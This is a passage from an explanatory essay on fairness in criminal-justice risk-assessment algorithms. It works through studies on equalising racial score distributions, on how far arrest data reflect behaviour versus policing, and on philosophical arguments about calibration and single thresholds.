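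The last row of the table shows a compromise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues sorted defendants into four bands, from no prior convictions to five or more, and equalised detention rates only within each band. This leaves in place any racial difference that comes from convictions and removes the rest, and it loses less than half as much accuracy as equalising rates overall. But someone has to decide which factors may justify a difference, and if every input counts as legitimate, the rule has no effect.

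The estimates depend on some debatable choices. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted a new arrest for a violent crime as a crime that detention would have prevented. They included everyone arrested for a violent crime within two years, but included others only if they had spent two full years out of custody. Someone with only one year of records was therefore included if arrested for a violent crime and excluded otherwise, which may make the defendants look more dangerous than they were. The 9% also applies only to a court that detains exactly 30% of defendants. At a different detention rate, the figure could be much higher or lower, as in the invented example of a court with 400, 600 or 800 places.

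A court could convert each score to a percentile within the defendant's racial group and detain everyone above the 70th percentile. This single threshold would detain the riskiest 30% of each group, the same people the court would detain by applying a separate threshold to each group's original scores.

### Why accuracy can look almost unchanged

Equalising seems to reduce accuracy far less when accuracy is measured by AUC. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* draws on a study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp (2020), who compared three ways of handling race in a tool for people under federal supervision after a conviction. One version left race out, another was "blinded" so that race could not influence scores through other inputs either, and the third had access to race. Skeem and Lowenkamp tested how well each version predicted arrest for a violent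 crime in a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people.

All the versions had an AUC of 0.71 or 0.72. Yet the correlation between scores and race ran from 0.00 to 0.21. If the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.21 means that their average scores are about 0.43 standard deviations apart, which is a noticeable difference. So removing the correlation changed the AUC by about one hundredth at most. (No correlation means equal average scores, but not necessarily equal high-risk shares.)

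Equalising scores can raise rearrests while barely changing the AUC. In the example of two groups with 1,000 people each, the AUC is 0.76 with accurate scores and 0.75 after the full equalisation that loses the least accuracy. But if a court detains 600 people by the equalised scores, it can expect 290 rearrests among the people it releases, up 12% from 260. The AUC averages over every possible pair of people, most of whom are far from the cut point, while the court's results depend on the people close to it. The 9% in Broward County is therefore compatible with the near-constant AUC among federal supervisees.

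The three versions differed more in calibration and errors. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving an algorithm access to race could produce the best calibration and the least imbalance in error rates. Access to race can help because the same input can mean different things in different groups, though most developers leave race out for the sake of fairness. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* gives the example of a tool that adds two points for each drug conviction if the defendant is white and one if the defendant is Black, because police disproportionately target Black people for drug arrests. If "high risk" begins at 10 points, a white defendant with two drug convictions and 6 points from the rest of their record gets the label, while a Black defendant with the same record has 8 points and does not.

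However, giving a model access to race can make the distributions either more or less similar. In the example with prior arrests above, the model that used race was the most accurate and had the widest gap. A developer has to decide what to use race for. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* takes this approach with models of general and violent reoffending, adjusting them to satisfy different definitions of fairness in turn so that users can compare the results.

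### When the trade-off was negligible

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more optimistic result. They studied four programmes with too few resources to help everyone:

- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San José, California, has more than 4,500 properties with multiple homes and could not inspect them all each year.
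- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students at risk of dropping out, and the researchers looked at the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.
- The fourth was a hypothetical service that would help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site.

In each case a model ranked the candidates, and the programme would help those at the top of the list. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of people on the list who had the problem. They measured fairness by comparing recall across groups, where recall is the share of all the people with the problem who made it onto the list. In Johnson County, recall was 40 to 100% higher among white people than among Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall by using a different cut point for each group. They set the cut points on one period's data and tested them on the next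 to see how the adjustment would have worked on new cases.

Recall became nearly equal for Black and white people, and precision hardly changed. In one test period in Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tried. The precision of the chosen models differed by no more than one point in any of the four programmes.

These results don't contradict the Broward estimate, because equal recall doesn't require equal distributions. If more people in one group have the problem, equal recall allows more of them to be on the list. In the example court with 600 places, equal recall would mean detaining about 273 people from Group A and 327 from Group B, instead of 300 from each. This would lead to about 22 extra rearrests, compared with 30 under equal detention.

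That still isn't negligible, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The invented court has nobody between a risk of 0.3 and 0.6, so it has to replace people at 0.6 with people at 0.3. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their programmes were better placed because each could help only a small number of people. The cut point was therefore high, with plenty of people who had the problem just above and just below it, so swapping some of one group for some of another changed little. The invented court was in a similar position when it had only 400 places, and equal detention didn't reduce accuracy.

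Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that trade-offs will be larger where a programme selects a bigger share of people, or where a model predicts much better for one group than for another. Detaining 30% of defendants selects a much bigger share than picking 500 people for outreach. When the researchers chose the best model separately for each group, the method did worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County data. This was probably because a model that looked best on so few people often did less well later.

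### Giving Black arrestees the risk profile of white arrestees

Richard Berk and his co-authors went furthest towards equal distributions. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) proposed training a tool on white people only. They were looking for a tool that enough people could accept, because people disagree stubbornly about what a fair one is. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) added two more steps in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*.

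Both papers use records of 300,000 arraignments in a large American metropolitan area. At an arraignment, held soon after an arrest, a magistrate reads out the charges and decides whether to release the person. About two-thirds of the people in the data were Black and one-third were white. Berk and Elzarka report that police later arrested 11% of the Black arrestees and 7% of the white arrestees for a violent crime. The corresponding shares were 32% and 35% for non-violent crime, and 56% and 58% for no new arrest. The difference to equalise would have been much smaller for a tool that predicted any arrest.

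Berk and colleagues predicted violent arrests over 21 months. They had about 70 possible inputs and used 21, mostly counts of serious prior arrests and current charges, along with age and gender. They left out race, postcode, employment, marital status, juvenile records and minor offences, because people with a stake in the tool had objected to them or were likely to. Some of the excluded inputs may have been useful predictors, so leaving them out may have reduced accuracy before the main adjustments began.

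Berk and colleagues trained a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories, on only white arrestees' records and outcomes, so it could not learn how Black and white people differ. They set it to treat a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm, so in principle it forecasts violence for anyone whose risk is above one in nine.

With such a cautious rule, the classifier forecast a violent arrest for 28% of the white arrestees in the test data, although only 7.5% had one. About 85% of these forecasts were wrong. When Berk and colleagues fed in Black arrestees' records, it forecast a violent arrest for 41%, although only 11% had one. Black arrestees were about one and a half times as likely as white arrestees both to have a violent arrest and to have one forecast, even though the gap was 13 percentage points in forecasts and only about 3.5 in actual arrests.

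The classifier was trained without any Black arrestees' records, so the gap between its predictions for Black and white arrestees had to come from differences in the inputs. Black arrestees were younger on average, had more prior arrests for violence and had faced their first adult charge at an earlier age. Berk and colleagues used optimal transport to change Black arrestees' records so that, taken together, they had the same distribution as white arrestees' records. In their illustration, an 18-year-old with three prior robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might become a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

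This is different from the cheapest way to equalise scores, in which both groups move towards a middle distribution. Here white arrestees' records stay as they are and Black arrestees' records move the whole way. (Whether white people's scores should be the standard is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

The computation needed so much memory that Berk and colleagues could transport only 4,000 records. They trained a random forest to estimate the transported records for everyone else. This makes the method usable on new cases, but the match is less exact.

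**Forecasting with prediction sets.** An ordinary classifier has to pick one outcome for each person, even when it rates both as almost equally likely. A conformal prediction set can instead contain one outcome, both or neither. To build one, a developer measures how far the classifier's estimated probabilities were from what happened in past cases that were not used to train it. If the classifier gave someone a 20% chance of a violent arrest, the miss is 0.2 if no arrest followed and 0.8 if one did. The developer then finds the size of miss that 95% of the past cases do not exceed.

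Suppose this limit is 0.7. For a new person with an estimated chance of 20%, "no violent arrest" would be a miss of 0.2 and goes into the set, while "violent arrest" would be a miss of 0.8 and stays out. For someone at 50%, both outcomes are within the limit, so both go into the set and the forecast is inconclusive. The set contains "violent arrest" alone only when the estimated chance is above 70%. If new cases come from the same population as the past ones, at least 95% of the sets will contain the true outcome.

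Berk and colleagues used 95% and got these results:

| Prediction set | White arrestees | Black arrestees, transported records | Black arrestees, estimated transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 39% | 39% | 43% |

With exact transport, the shares of white and Black arrestees with each set are identical to the nearest percentage point. With the version that would work on new cases, a small gap returns. Its effect on detention depends on how the magistrate treats sets that contain both outcomes. If the magistrate detains only arrestees whose set contains a violent arrest alone, the detention rate is 3% for both groups. If the magistrate also detains those whose set contains both outcomes, the rates are 42% for white arrestees and 46% for Black arrestees. The sets also show that many of the original forecasts were weak.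 The classifier had forecast violence for 28% of white arrestees, but only 3% have a set that contains violence alone.

The prediction sets are a different kind of forecast, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 41% before transport. For a more direct comparison, Berk and colleagues report that the classifier forecast violence for 30% of their 4,000 transported records, close to the 28% for white arrestees. The error rates were also nearly the same as for white arrestees.

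That last result is weak evidence about accuracy because Berk and colleagues transported the outcomes along with the inputs in this test. This lowered the rate of violent arrest among Black arrestees in the data from 11% to 7.5%, and they then checked the classifier's forecasts against the altered outcomes. The 95% guarantee is similarly limited because it covers white arrestees and extends to Black arrestees only under assumptions about how police would have treated them if they were white. Berk and colleagues themselves call those assumptions unrealistic.

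The study shows that near-equal distributions are achievable on a large set of real records, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Berk and colleagues argue that the usual measure would be misleading, since recorded arrests may reflect unequal policing. By that measure, their approach adds more error than equalising requires. If accurate scores for one group move all the way to the other group's distribution, and the moving group is two-thirds of the population, the added squared error is about three times the theoretical minimum for equalising the two distributions.

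### Does anyone lose?

Berk and colleagues defend their method as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Black arrestees as a group get more favourable forecasts, and white arrestees keep the forecasts they would have had if there were no Black arrestees. Berk and Elzarka had earlier argued that "no Whites would be harmed" by such a tool. In the later paper, Berk and colleagues claim this only for groups on average and leave open what happens to individuals.

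This is reasonable as a claim about forecasts, at least if the court's existing tool treats white people in the same way. It is less secure once the forecasts affect decisions. Suppose a jail has a fixed number of places, as in the Broward estimates. If fewer Black arrestees have a high-risk forecast, the court will fill some of the places with people who would previously have gone home, including some white people whose forecasts have not changed.

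The claim also leaves out victims. Berk and Elzarka themselves note that violent crimes are usually committed within racial groups, so when Black defendants commit them after a magistrate releases them, the victims are disproportionately Black. They estimate that the difference between 7% and 11% amounts to several thousand more victims.

By a rough calculation, the adjustment could lead to about 2,400 more people with a violent arrest within 21 months. The data cover about 200,000 Black arrestees, so lowering the share with a forecast of violence from 41% to 30% would remove that forecast for about 22,000 people. The calculation assumes that magistrates would have detained all of them and now release them, and that police later arrest 11% for a violent crime, the average for Black arrestees. The true figure could be well below this, because magistrates don't follow forecasts mechanically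 and released everyone in these data. A full account would also weigh the harm to victims against what the 22,000 people and their families, many of whom live in the same neighbourhoods as the victims, gain from avoiding jail.

When Berk and colleagues assess the classifier's performance, they estimate that detaining the white arrestees it flags might prevent more than 2,000 violent crimes. If those prevented crimes count in the tool's favour, the crimes that follow from withdrawing a forecast must count against the adjustment, and it is no longer true that nobody loses. Berk and colleagues could answer that a risk tool ends with its forecast, and that decisions and their consequences belong to the rest of the justice system, but their own estimate already includes those consequences.

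## Do the differences in the data reflect behaviour or policing?

The differences reflect both behaviour and policing, in proportions that depend on the offence. For drug offences, good evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who do the same thing. For violent offences, much of the difference already appears in victims' accounts, before police arrest anyone. No dataset records offending itself, so nobody knows exactly how much behaviour and policing each contribute to differences in the rearrests that risk tools predict.

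### From offence to rearrest

A rearrest normally requires someone to commit an offence and police to detect it and make an arrest. (Police also arrest innocent people, which the calculation below leaves out.) If "detection" covers everything after the offence, then:

rearrest rate = share of people who reoffend × share of reoffenders whom police detect

Suppose 52% of people in both Group A and Group B reoffend, but police detect 50% of the reoffenders in A and 69% in B. The rearrest rates are then 26% and 36%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 people in each group. A tool trained on these records would give Group B higher scores, and anyone who checked its scores against rearrests would find them well calibrated.

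The same rates would also result if 52% of Group A and 72% of Group B reoffended and police detected half of the reoffenders in each group. We therefore can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it comes from policing without an outside estimate of detection rates. The table shows how much of the 10-point gap would remain if police detected reoffenders in Group B at the same rate as in Group A.

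| Actual detection in B, relative to A | B's rearrest rate at A's level of detection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | 40% | 14 points |
| Equal | 36% | 10 points |
| 1.2 times | 30% | 4 points |
| 1.38 times | 26% | None |
| 1.6 times | 22.5% | 3.5 points in the other direction |

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) presents a formal test in which an evaluator varies the assumed level of bias in the rearrest data and sees how conclusions about a tool's calibration or error rates change.

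The formula gives each reoffender one chance of arrest, but people who offend often have many. If police detect 10% of offences in A and 13.8% in B, someone who offends once is 1.38 times as likely to be arrested in B as in A. After ten offences, the chance of at least one arrest is 65% in A and 77% in B, a ratio of about 1.2. In relative terms, unequal detection therefore matters most for people who offend rarely.

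### Drugs and driving

Police find most drug and driving offences through patrols and stops rather than victims' reports, so arrest data for these offences depend heavily on where police look and whom they stop. According to national survey data cited in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), Black people account for 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. On those figures, police made about 2.9 times as many drug arrests per Black user as per non-Black user.

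That ratio mixes arrests for using drugs with arrests for selling them. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) separates the two using a national survey that asks people about both their offences and their arrests. Among men who said they had used drugs, sold drugs or driven under the influence, Black men were more likely than white men to report an arrest. The survey depends on honest answers and misses people in prison, but it allows a comparison between people who admit to the same conduct.

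Speeding is one of the few offences researchers can observe directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone locations from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to receive a citation. If detection of reoffending differed by that much, two groups with the same behaviour could have rearrest rates of 26% and 32 to 35%. But a speeding ticket is not an arrest, and the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the findings may not extend beyond Lyft drivers or Florida.

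### Violence

Victims of violence can often describe the offender, which gives researchers a source that doesn't depend on arrests. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021) compares a national survey of victims with the FBI's arrest counts. It reports that Black people made up 29% of the violent offenders victims described, 35% of those in incidents police heard about, and 33% of the people police arrested. Black people were about 13% of the population, so most of their over-representation among arrestees already appears in victims' survey answers.

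The three percentages also show where detection differs. Compared with all the incidents that victims described, arrests were about 1.2 times as likely for Black offenders as for others. Compared with only the incidents known to police, they were about 0.9 times as likely. The excess seems to arise because incidents with Black offenders reach the police more often, and not from what police do next. (These ratios are rough, since the survey and the arrest counts measure violence differently.)

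Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white:

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
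|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

Much of the statewide difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from geography. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

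Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police in areas with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either would be unjust to Black victims, and would also make rearrest records understate violent reoffending by Black people. A tool built on one county's records would avoid most of this distortion, which is more of a risk for tools built on records from many places.

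Other evidence suggests that policing contributes to the differences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. To hold the place and incident constant, Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger compared Black and white people who committed crimes together. They found that the Black partner was more likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues describe that difference as slight, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the same study for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people.

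Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, but the size and even the direction of the estimated effect changed depending on which incidents they included. They conclude that arrest is an unreliable proxy even for violent offending.

The case for real differences is strongest for murder. Mayson (2019) calculates in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the national murder arrest rate in 2017 was about seven times as high for Black people as for white people. Arrest rates per murder were fairly similar in the 16 states, so unequal detection is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

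### What unequal detection does to scores

Most tools count prior arrests or convictions, so unequal detection affects their inputs as well as the outcome they predict. Suppose police make an arrest for one in 10 drug offences in one group and one in 20 in another. Two prior arrests then correspond to about 20 offences in the first group and 40 in the second, but a tool counts both records the same.

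Zilka and colleagues tried to measure the effect on four tools: two arrest scales from the PSA, one pretrial tool from Virginia and one British reconviction scale. They took court records from Harris County, Texas, and added simulated undetected offences, using national surveys to estimate how many offences each group committed per arrest. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex and a similar age, matching them first on arrests alone and then on arrests plus simulated offences.

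| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Gap, matched on all offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% of the scale | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

A gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point on the PSA's scale from 1 to 6. An evaluator who matched people only on arrests would miss most of the gap.

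These estimates depend heavily on a simulation in which Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one Texas county. No public data show how closely people's undetected offences correlate with their arrests. The Black–white gap persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the survey data on that group were too limited for a reliable estimate. Because the study compares people who offended equally, it doesn't show how much of the overall difference in average scores comes from unequal detection.

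### Missing outcomes for people in detention

Rearrest records also leave out what detained people would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as selective labels, in which judges' past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

The missing outcomes can hide a racial gap or create one. Suppose Groups D and E each have 50 people with a 20% risk of rearrest and 50 with a 60% risk, so the average is 40% in both. In Group D, judges detain 20 of the riskier people, and police rearrest 35% of those released. In Group E, judges detain all 50 of the riskier people, so police rearrest only 20% of those released. The records make Group E look much safer. If judges had chosen the 50 detainees in Group E at random, the rate would be 40%, and Group E would look riskier than Group D.

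One remedy uses differences between judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. Suppose a court assigns cases at random. A strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and police rearrest 12 of them. A lenient judge would release the same 60 and 30 more, and police would rearrest 22.5 of those 90 on average. The additional 30 people account for 10.5 rearrests, so their average risk of rearrest is 35%. This comparison doesn't measure the risk of the last 10 defendants, whom neither judge releases.

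*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject similar cases. This assumes the decision-makers are right when they agree. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in these outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Even a perfect method would recover only the missing arrest outcomes, which unequal detection would still affect.

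### Is the loss of accuracy an illusion?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints reduce a model's accuracy only as measured against biased arrest data. If rearrest records exaggerate Black defendants' risk of reoffending, a model that fits those records less well may predict actual offending better.

In principle, equal average scores can fit reoffending best even when unequal averages fit rearrests best, as in the example where 52% of both groups reoffend. But to apply the argument to COMPAS, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai need evidence of how much the records exaggerate the difference between groups, and their experiments don't provide it.

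**The claim that models amplify bias.** Using ProPublica's file of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that race alone made Black people's scores 12 to 19% higher than those of similar people. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the appendix's table of variables has no count of prior arrests or convictions. Some of the difference may therefore reflect longer records.

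They then trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, on the same file. In their results, the "disparate impact ratio" is the share of other people labelled high-risk divided by the share of Black people labelled high-risk, although their text defines it the other way round. A ratio of 1 would mean equal shares. It was 0.48 in the data and 0.37 in the model's predictions, so Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions.

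Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the increase to training the model on a biased outcome. But any model that turns probabilities into yes-or-no labels can widen a gap. In the first example above, with 100 people in each group, police rearrest 40% of Group A and 30% of Group B, a ratio of 0.75. The tool's scores are perfectly calibrated, yet it labels 50% of A and 25% of B high risk, a ratio of 0.5. The wider gap still matters to the people labelled, but it is not evidence of a biased outcome.

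Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next looked for a version of the model that rated nearly equal shares of Black people and everyone else as high-risk. They report that its accuracy was, in relative terms, 30.93% lower for Black people (52.5%, down from 76.0%) and 4.51% lower for everyone else (78.2%, down from 81.9%).

"Accuracy" here appears to mean agreement with COMPAS. According to the appendix, the model learned to predict COMPAS's own score, with 5 to 10 counted as high, although the main text starts "high" at 6. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that this file doesn't show who reoffended. The 30.93% therefore measures how much less often the adjusted model agreed with COMPAS, not how equalising would affect rearrests or crimes.

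To compare the labels with rearrests, they used a second file that follows people for two years. For Black people, they report that false negatives fell from 63 to 2 and false positives rose from 107 to 250. These counts make sense only if "positive" means no rearrest, which is also how the article's conclusion uses the term. Under the article's earlier definition of "positive" as high risk, the counts would mean a large rise in false alarms. They would also mean that police rearrested 58% of the Black people and 71% of the others, whereas *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* gives a rate of 38% for Black and white defendants together.

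In plain terms, the results were:

| | Black people, original model | Black people, equalised | Others, original model | Others, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Labelled high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Labelled high risk, no rearrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Labelled low risk, then rearrested | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Labels that matched the outcome | 72.6% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

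The adjusted model makes the share of people labelled high risk nearly equal across groups by labelling almost everyone low risk. Labelling everyone low risk would have been right for 57.8% of Black people and 71.3% of others, so the model has lost most of its ability to predict rearrest.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai regard the rise in missed rearrests as a correction for biased policing. They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but say it doesn't reduce safety if it corrects by about the right amount or less. The assumption most favourable to them is that both groups reoffend at the same rate and policing explains the whole gap in rearrests. Police rearrested 262 of the 621 Black people. At the rate for everyone else, they would have rearrested about 178, so unequal policing would account for about 84 rearrests. The adjusted model misses 143 more rearrests of Black people than the original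 model. It also misses 47 more among other people, which bias against Black people can't explain.

Unequal detection also doesn't make the extra arrests mistaken. If police catch a larger share of the Black people who reoffend, those people have still reoffended, and a low-risk label for them is still wrong. The records are wrong about the reoffenders in the other group whom police never caught. The argument is stronger if many of the arrests are wrongful, or are for minor offences that shouldn't count. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say courts should care about violent crime, but their counts don't separate violent rearrests from others.

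In another experiment, they constrained the model to have similar error rates across groups. The share of labels that matched rearrest outcomes barely changed, falling from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black people and from 78.5% to 77.5% for others. But that model still labelled 25% of Black people and 10% of others high risk. The experiment shows that some fairness constraints can reduce accuracy only slightly, even when accuracy is measured against rearrests, but it doesn't show that equalising the high-risk shares would.

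They also cite research on "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem usually has several equally accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps than others. A developer who looks for a model with smaller gaps may be able to shrink a gap without losing accuracy. As shown earlier, however, switching models can't remove a difference in average scores if the scores stay calibrated.

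### Three sources of a gap

Mayson distinguishes distorted records from real differences in offending because they need different remedies. Real differences can come from past injustice or from other causes, such as age.

Age alone could produce the gap in the example. Suppose police rearrest 50% of people under 25 and 20% of older people, whatever their group. If 20% of Group A and 53% of Group B are under 25, the rearrest rates are 26% and 36%, and better records wouldn't change them.

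Better records wouldn't remove racial differences in offending caused by past injustice. Mayson attributes racial differences in crimes of poverty to a society that has segregated minority communities and denied them money and opportunities. She stresses that such differences don't show that any group is innately more prone to crime. Whether these differences oblige a court to adjust accurate scores is a moral question.

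The sources of these differences are hard to separate. One group may be younger in the records partly because police stop more of its teenagers. Enforcement can also affect arrests years later. Russell cites research which found that, among young people with similar behaviour, those who had contact with the juvenile justice system were twice as likely to be arrested as adults. Unequal policing of 15-year-olds could therefore widen the gap in arrests at 25, even if police treated everyone equally by then.

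If biased recording contributes to a gap, even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to correct the target, the event the tool predicts. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest leaving out categories as skewed as drug arrests. A developer could also predict only violent arrests, although these are rarer and give the model less data to learn from. Mayson argues that if no available records fairly represent the crime that matters, courts have no basis for predicting it.

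A better target may bring the distributions closer together or push them further apart. In Berk and Elzarka's arraignment records, switching the target from arrests of any kind to arrests for violent offences would widen the gap between Black and white people from 2 percentage points to 4. In the table of detection rates, correcting the records makes the two groups' averages equal only if detection is 1.38 times as likely in Group B. Even with equal averages, the distributions could differ, as they do for Groups A and C.

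## What is the case for letting accurate differences stand?

Suppose a developer has corrected the records as far as possible and the most accurate scores still differ between racial groups. Some people defend using those scores unchanged by arguing that equalising them would be unfair to individual defendants, or at least that fairness doesn't require it. Others argue that equalising them would hurt the people it is meant to help.

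### Equal treatment for equal risk

The simplest argument compares defendants of different races who pose the same risk:

1. A court detains people before trial because of the risk they pose, so two people who pose the same risk have an equal claim to release.
2. A single threshold gives both of them the same result.
3. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, a court can usually equalise detention rates only by detaining some people and releasing others with the same risk, because of their race.
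4. Equalising is therefore unfair to some individuals in a way that a single threshold is not.

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this view in the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treating "similarly risky people similarly". Mayson likewise holds that if risk is the reason for restraining people, equality means treating equally risky people alike.

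The argument allows a tool to use race or sex, since a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk and so hold women to a stricter standard. But it rules out different risk cutoffs for different groups. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* gives the example of a system that labels white defendants high risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants only from a score of 8. If the scores are equally accurate for both groups, a white defendant and a Black defendant who both score 7 pose the same risk but get different labels.

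On this view, the relevant comparison is between people closest to the cut point. The least risky Black defendant in detention should pose the same risk as the least risky white defendant in detention. Overall detention rates and error rates also depend on people far from the cut point, which economists call the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that group differences in these rates reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of decisions.

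They calculate the effect of separate thresholds in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. If society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime, the best single threshold is a risk of 25%. The best thresholds that equalise detention rates are 16% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. A white defendant with a risk of 20% would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a risk of 30% would go home. (The 2018 paper prints the two groups' thresholds the wrong way round, but its conclusions only make sense if the lower one applies to white defendants.)

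One objection is that courts should consider more than risk. Drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. If the harm were 24% greater, the best threshold for Black defendants would rise from 25% to 31%. But the court would still have no reason to lower the threshold for white defendants to 16%. The court would detain fewer Black defendants and the same number of white ones, so the detention rates would move closer without becoming equal.

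A defender of the single threshold can also reply that the court should consider the harm to each person directly. Corbett-Davies and Goel note, for example, that detaining single parents may do more harm than detaining people without children. A white single parent has the same claim to leniency as a Black one, so race would be a poor substitute for asking whether a defendant has children at home.

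### Coins and rooms

It is possible to reject that argument and still doubt that fairness requires equal distributions. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria, including calibration within groups, equal error rates and equal high-risk shares. He argues as follows:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
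2. A perfectly fair algorithm can violate every one of the eleven except calibration.
3. So fairness requires none of the others.

In his example of a perfectly fair algorithm, everyone receives a coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to Room A or Room B. The algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

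Hedden puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a label of 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a label of 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of people with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
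| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |

The two rooms have no scores in common, so their distributions are about as unequal as they could be. Yet the base rates are the same, the algorithm doesn't use information about which room someone is in, and no other method could predict the coins better. It seems absurd to call the algorithm unfair to anyone because of their room.

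Hedden adds a second version to show that the argument doesn't depend on coins. In this version, people scored by any calibrated tool that predicts something like reoffending are randomly assigned to two rooms. Even if past injustice has affected their records, and the scores and errors differ between the rooms, the tool doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

Hedden gives another reason not to require that the same share of each group be rated high-risk. When base rates differ, even perfect predictions violate this requirement, and that alone would presumably not make them unfair.

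He argues more tentatively for calibration, saying only that fairness "perhaps" requires it. Without calibration, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Hedden argues against the claim that unequal scores are unfair in themselves, but he doesn't think a fair prediction settles what a court should do. He compares the choice to charging drivers for using busy roads, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes. Similarly, a government could leave the scores alone and address racial inequality in other ways. If that isn't feasible and the scores do serious harm to a disadvantaged group, he thinks there can be good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

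### Are people like coins?

Race is very different from being in a room. Hedden acknowledges that race has been a basis of oppression and influences both people's behaviour and the information that tools use. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require a given criterion. He is right, but a critic could make the narrower claim that fairness requires the criterion for groups with a history of oppression, which the rooms example doesn't refute.

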